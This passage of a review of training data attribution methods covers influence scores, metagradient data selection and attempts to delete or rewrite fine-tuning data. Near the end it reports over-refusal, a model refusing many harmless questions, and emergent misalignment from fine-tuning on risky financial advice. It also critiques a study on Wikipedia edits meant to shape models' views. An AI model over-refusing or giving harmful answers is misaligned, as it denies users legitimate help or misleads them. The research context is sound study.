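In each of five runs with random data orders, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare queries were all edits, which would happen by chance in about one run in 1,250. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance. Mentioning the same company as the query evidently wasn't enough to move an edit up the ranking.

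The control passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, so a keyword search might have separated the two groups just as well. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of these edits from that of any other text on the subject. They also ran a stricter comparison that paired each of 36 edited sections with another section of the same article. Ranked by TrackStar scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the edited sections made up 68% of the top five for welfare queries and 52% for general ones.

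The rankings of individual edits were less stable. A passage about a restaurant group's slow progress in giving up eggs from caged hens reached the top ten in four of the five MAGIC runs, and several others reached it in three. The edits that recurred tended to include dates, names of organisations and specific commitments.

To check the MAGIC scores, Brazilek and colleagues left out five subsets of the documents in each run. The predicted order of the effects matched the actual order in all ten runs. Five subsets give only weak evidence about any one run, because a random ordering would match perfectly one time in 120. They report a p-value below 10⁻²³, but an exact test on five subsets can't give a p-value below 1/120. Ten perfect results are very unlikely to be luck, but Brazilek and colleagues don't say how they chose the subsets. Grouping documents by score would have made the check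 much easier to pass, as it did in Quirke and colleagues' tests.

The experiment by Brazilek and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the editing group, doesn't support their conclusion that the edits already shape how leading commercial models discuss animal welfare. The edits were 118 of the 236 fine-tuning documents, but in a pretraining set the size of Olmo 3's main mix, they would be one in 33 million. The researchers estimate that the influence would shrink only two- to fivefold in a leading model, but they calculate this from the roughly one trillion tokens in the small model's pretraining data, not from the 236 documents whose influence they measured. They also measured how well the model predicts text, and a change in that may not affect what a chatbot tells its users.

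### Do high-scoring examples have the property in question?

*Under the Influence* reports a more controlled test, on pretraining data. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model answered a question correctly, it had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly among about 5 million candidates.

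Each candidate training example's score was its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one that differed only in the relevant property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The share of the ten highest-scoring examples that had this property varied widely by construction. The best influence method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". It reached no more than 51% for questions beginning with words like "which" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context. BM25, a keyword search, found reflexives every time and matched the best influence method on the questions, but it did worse on the other two constructions and on facts.

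Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it shows "boy" agreeing with a masculine pronoun.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did in a model trained on Wikipedia. When the researchers used K-FAC to rank the Wikipedia sentences by influence on the correct answer, 19% of the top ten mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. About a fifth were fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these fragments rank highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

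A sentence that mentions only one of the names may still have helped teach the fact. When the researchers removed the sentences that supported the facts, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on 3,221 of those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so models can evidently learn many facts from less direct evidence. The removed sentences also included some that mentioned only one name, if that name was fairly rare. The researchers counted these one-name sentences as misses when they scored the rankings.

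The researchers didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked sentences, which would have shown whether those sentences affected the output. Their results therefore show how often high-scoring examples are relevant to an output, but not how much those examples influenced it. The researchers also left out MAGIC because it's difficult to apply to many queries.

### Examples that state a fact and examples that teach it

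Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar mismatch in a much larger model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar to search the whole pretraining set of an 8-billion-parameter model, which held 365 million passages of web text. TrackStar turns the gradient of each passage or query z into a shorter vector:

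G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇ℓ(z) / √V)

Here V is the optimiser's estimate of the average squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing by √V stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the result. P is a random projection that reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. R is an estimate of the curvature, computed from the gradients of both training passages and queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they have in common, such as the wording of the question. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the query's and the passage's vectors, so a passage can't score highly just because its gradient is large.

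Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates. They measured how well each method found sentences that state the fact, using two figures. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if such a sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The other figure is the share of facts with such a sentence in the top ten. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten sentences separately and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer. Chang and colleagues (2025) gave these results when they presented the work at a conference:

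| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko (text similarity) | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |

TrackStar was worse than either search method at finding statements of a fact, but the passages it selected raised the probability of the answer 2.2 times as much as BM25's. Many of the influential passages in the pretraining data didn't state the fact but supported the answer in other ways, such as by making a name more familiar or showing what kind of answer usually follows such a question. Models with more parameters and more training relied more on passages that stated the fact.

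This test trains the finished model further, so it doesn't show where the model got its facts. The candidates came from Wikipedia and the model had trained on a different collection, so it may never have seen many of them. But the test gives good evidence that stating a fact is different from teaching it to a model.

TRAK's near-zero score depends heavily on the size of the candidate pool. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only 300 distractors per query, as earlier studies had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. The Wikipedia-edits experiment used a similarly small pool of 236 documents.

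### Choosing training data with metagradients

Scores can help improve a training set even if they don't predict the effects of retraining accurately. Methods that do equally well on practical tasks may still rank the training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Rankings based on gradients, the models' internal states and text similarity agreed only weakly with one another. A method's success on a practical task is therefore weak evidence that its ranking is correct.

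Engstrom and colleagues tested metagradients for choosing data. Their procedure tracks how many copies of each candidate are in the training set and adjusts these counts gradually:

1. Train on a random selection of the candidates.
2. Calculate how the loss on a small target set would change if the run included slightly more of each candidate at one chosen training step.
3. Pick a random fraction of the candidates. Add a copy of each one that would lower the target loss, and remove a copy of each one that would raise it.
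4. Train again with the new counts and repeat.

The second step includes every candidate, so even those outside the current selection get a derivative. The third step uses only the sign of the derivative, so the predicted size of the effect doesn't need to be right. Because the procedure recalculates the derivatives after each change, it doesn't rely on a single linear prediction for a completely different dataset.

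Engstrom and colleagues first tried metagradient selection on the smallest version of DataComp, a competition in which entrants choose images and captions from a fixed pool and the organisers' program trains a model on them. The score is an average over 38 benchmarks. Training on the whole pool scored 0.13, the previous best entry 0.18 and metagradient selection 0.22. They built their target set from spare data for some of the same benchmarks, such as ImageNet's training images, so the gain comes from choosing data for known tests.

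Their second test used about 270,000 instructions and answers to fine-tune Gemma-2B. LESS, the baseline method, also selects data by comparing gradients.

| Training data | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Chosen with metagradients | 42.5% | 36.7% |

These gains are small, even though MAGIC predicted the effects of random deletions almost perfectly when Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the same model on a dataset of about the same size. However accurate the predictions are, the available data limit how much selection can help. The selection procedure also showed signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising because it adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples.

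### Learning how much weight to give noisy data

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses metagradients to adjust each example's weight continuously instead of adding and removing whole copies. The researchers trained reward models, which give higher scores to the answers people prefer for a given prompt. Most of the training data came from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. The data included 155,577 comparisons, some careless or off-topic. The target was a smaller, carefully labelled set of comparisons in science, mathematics and coding.

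The procedure divides a training run into segments and updates the weights after each one, using the derivative through that segment. Other methods use the derivative through only one update. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) describes this as common practice, because solving the full problem for every change in the weights would take too much computation. The reward-model researchers divided their runs into at most 20 segments, and found that segments nearly as short as a single update significantly worsened the results. They suggest that using such short segments may partly explain earlier failures to learn useful weights.

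With equal weights, the reward model's loss on unseen science, mathematics and coding comparisons was 0.663. Random guessing would give 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these subjects. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, which raised the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the preferred answer from 52% to 57%.

In a separate comparison, the learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, while the best result from selecting examples with TRAK was 0.619. The learned weights could take any non-negative value and changed repeatedly, whereas TRAK scored the data once to decide which examples to keep, so the lower loss doesn't show that metagradients gave more accurate scores.

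Weighting also made low-quality labels more useful. When every example counted equally, adding 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini to 45,000 human labels gave a worse model than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the combined data gave the best model.

Weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion. This is surprising, given how little Lee and colleagues' rankings of individual examples carried over between similar runs. The weights may have carried over because they mainly capture which kinds of example help, which was much more consistent across those runs. The reward-model results fit this explanation. A simple rule that set each weight from a numerical summary of the text worked about as well as separate weights for every example, and it also helped with examples outside the data used to learn it.

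### Deciding which robot demonstrations to collect

*GUILD* uses MAGIC scores to decide which data to collect next. It aims to prepare a robot for a place where recording demonstrations is difficult, such as someone's home, by recording them elsewhere. A vision-language model proposes tasks, people or scripts demonstrate each one a few times, and the robot's control network trains on the results. MAGIC estimates how each demonstration affects the loss on a few demonstrations from the target setting, and the next batch comes from the task with the best average score. Every few batches, the vision-language model receives the ranking and suggests new tasks.

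The researchers compared GUILD with several simpler strategies. Three of them used the same model to propose tasks, so the comparison shows what the scores add. One divided the recordings evenly among the proposed tasks, another favoured tasks that looked similar to the target, and the third judged each task by training control networks on different amounts of its data. On three simulated target tasks, GUILD matched or beat every alternative. It also did better on average than eight roboticists who planned the data collection themselves.

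In tests with real robots on four target tasks, training on recordings that GUILD chose from a fixed pool gave better results than training on the whole pool, even though the pool included data from the target environment. When GUILD could design its own tasks, it improved performance by about 25% on average over dividing the recordings evenly. The robots made only 20 attempts at each task, so chance could easily change the success rate on one task by ten percentage points.

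These results show that the scores were useful, but the researchers didn't test whether the scores predict the effect of leaving out a demonstration. GUILD doesn't need such predictions, because it only has to identify a task that would benefit from more recordings, and it recalculates the scores after every batch.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Deleting the highest-scoring examples often achieves little. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples. They then tried to remove habits that appeared during fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, with classifiers based on the model's internal activity, and with another language model that read every example. Whichever method they used, removing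 the top 10% or 25% rarely worked better than removing random examples. The exception was the model's habit of refusing harmful requests, which they were able to reduce.

The researchers also ran a test in which they knew which data were responsible for the model's behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture made the model give harmful answers on other subjects too, a problem known as emergent misalignment. They then removed half of the examples and retrained the model.

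| How they chose the examples | Share that were financial advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did only slightly better than chance, so inaccurate scores may explain some of the failures. But the classifier and the language model did well here and still couldn't remove most of the other habits. Fine-tuning only on coding problems also produced most of them. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had picked up these habits before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, removing a small group of fine-tuning examples wouldn't eliminate the habits, even if the examples were ranked perfectly.

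Luo and colleagues had little success with deleting or upweighting high-scoring examples, but rewriting them had much stronger effects. They kept each prompt and replaced the response with one declining to answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer. "Helpful" and "harmful" refer to the effect EK-FAC predicted for the original examples.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
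|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. In a comparison on the smallest model, they also worked better than TRAK and several simpler selection methods. This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because they predict the effect of giving the original response more or less weight, whereas rewriting replaces that response. Rewriting examples from both ends of the ranking worked, so a large positive or negative score may just mean that the prompt is closely related to the behaviour.

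Rewriting can also have side effects. Luo and colleagues used the same approach to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests more often. Rewriting the "helpful" examples raised its score on one set of harmful requests from 79% to 88%, while rewriting random examples left it at about 80%. But the model's score on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous fell from 52% to 25%, because it refused too many of them. Rewriting also doesn't always change the targeted behaviour. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their training documents, the fine-tuned model still used bold just as often.
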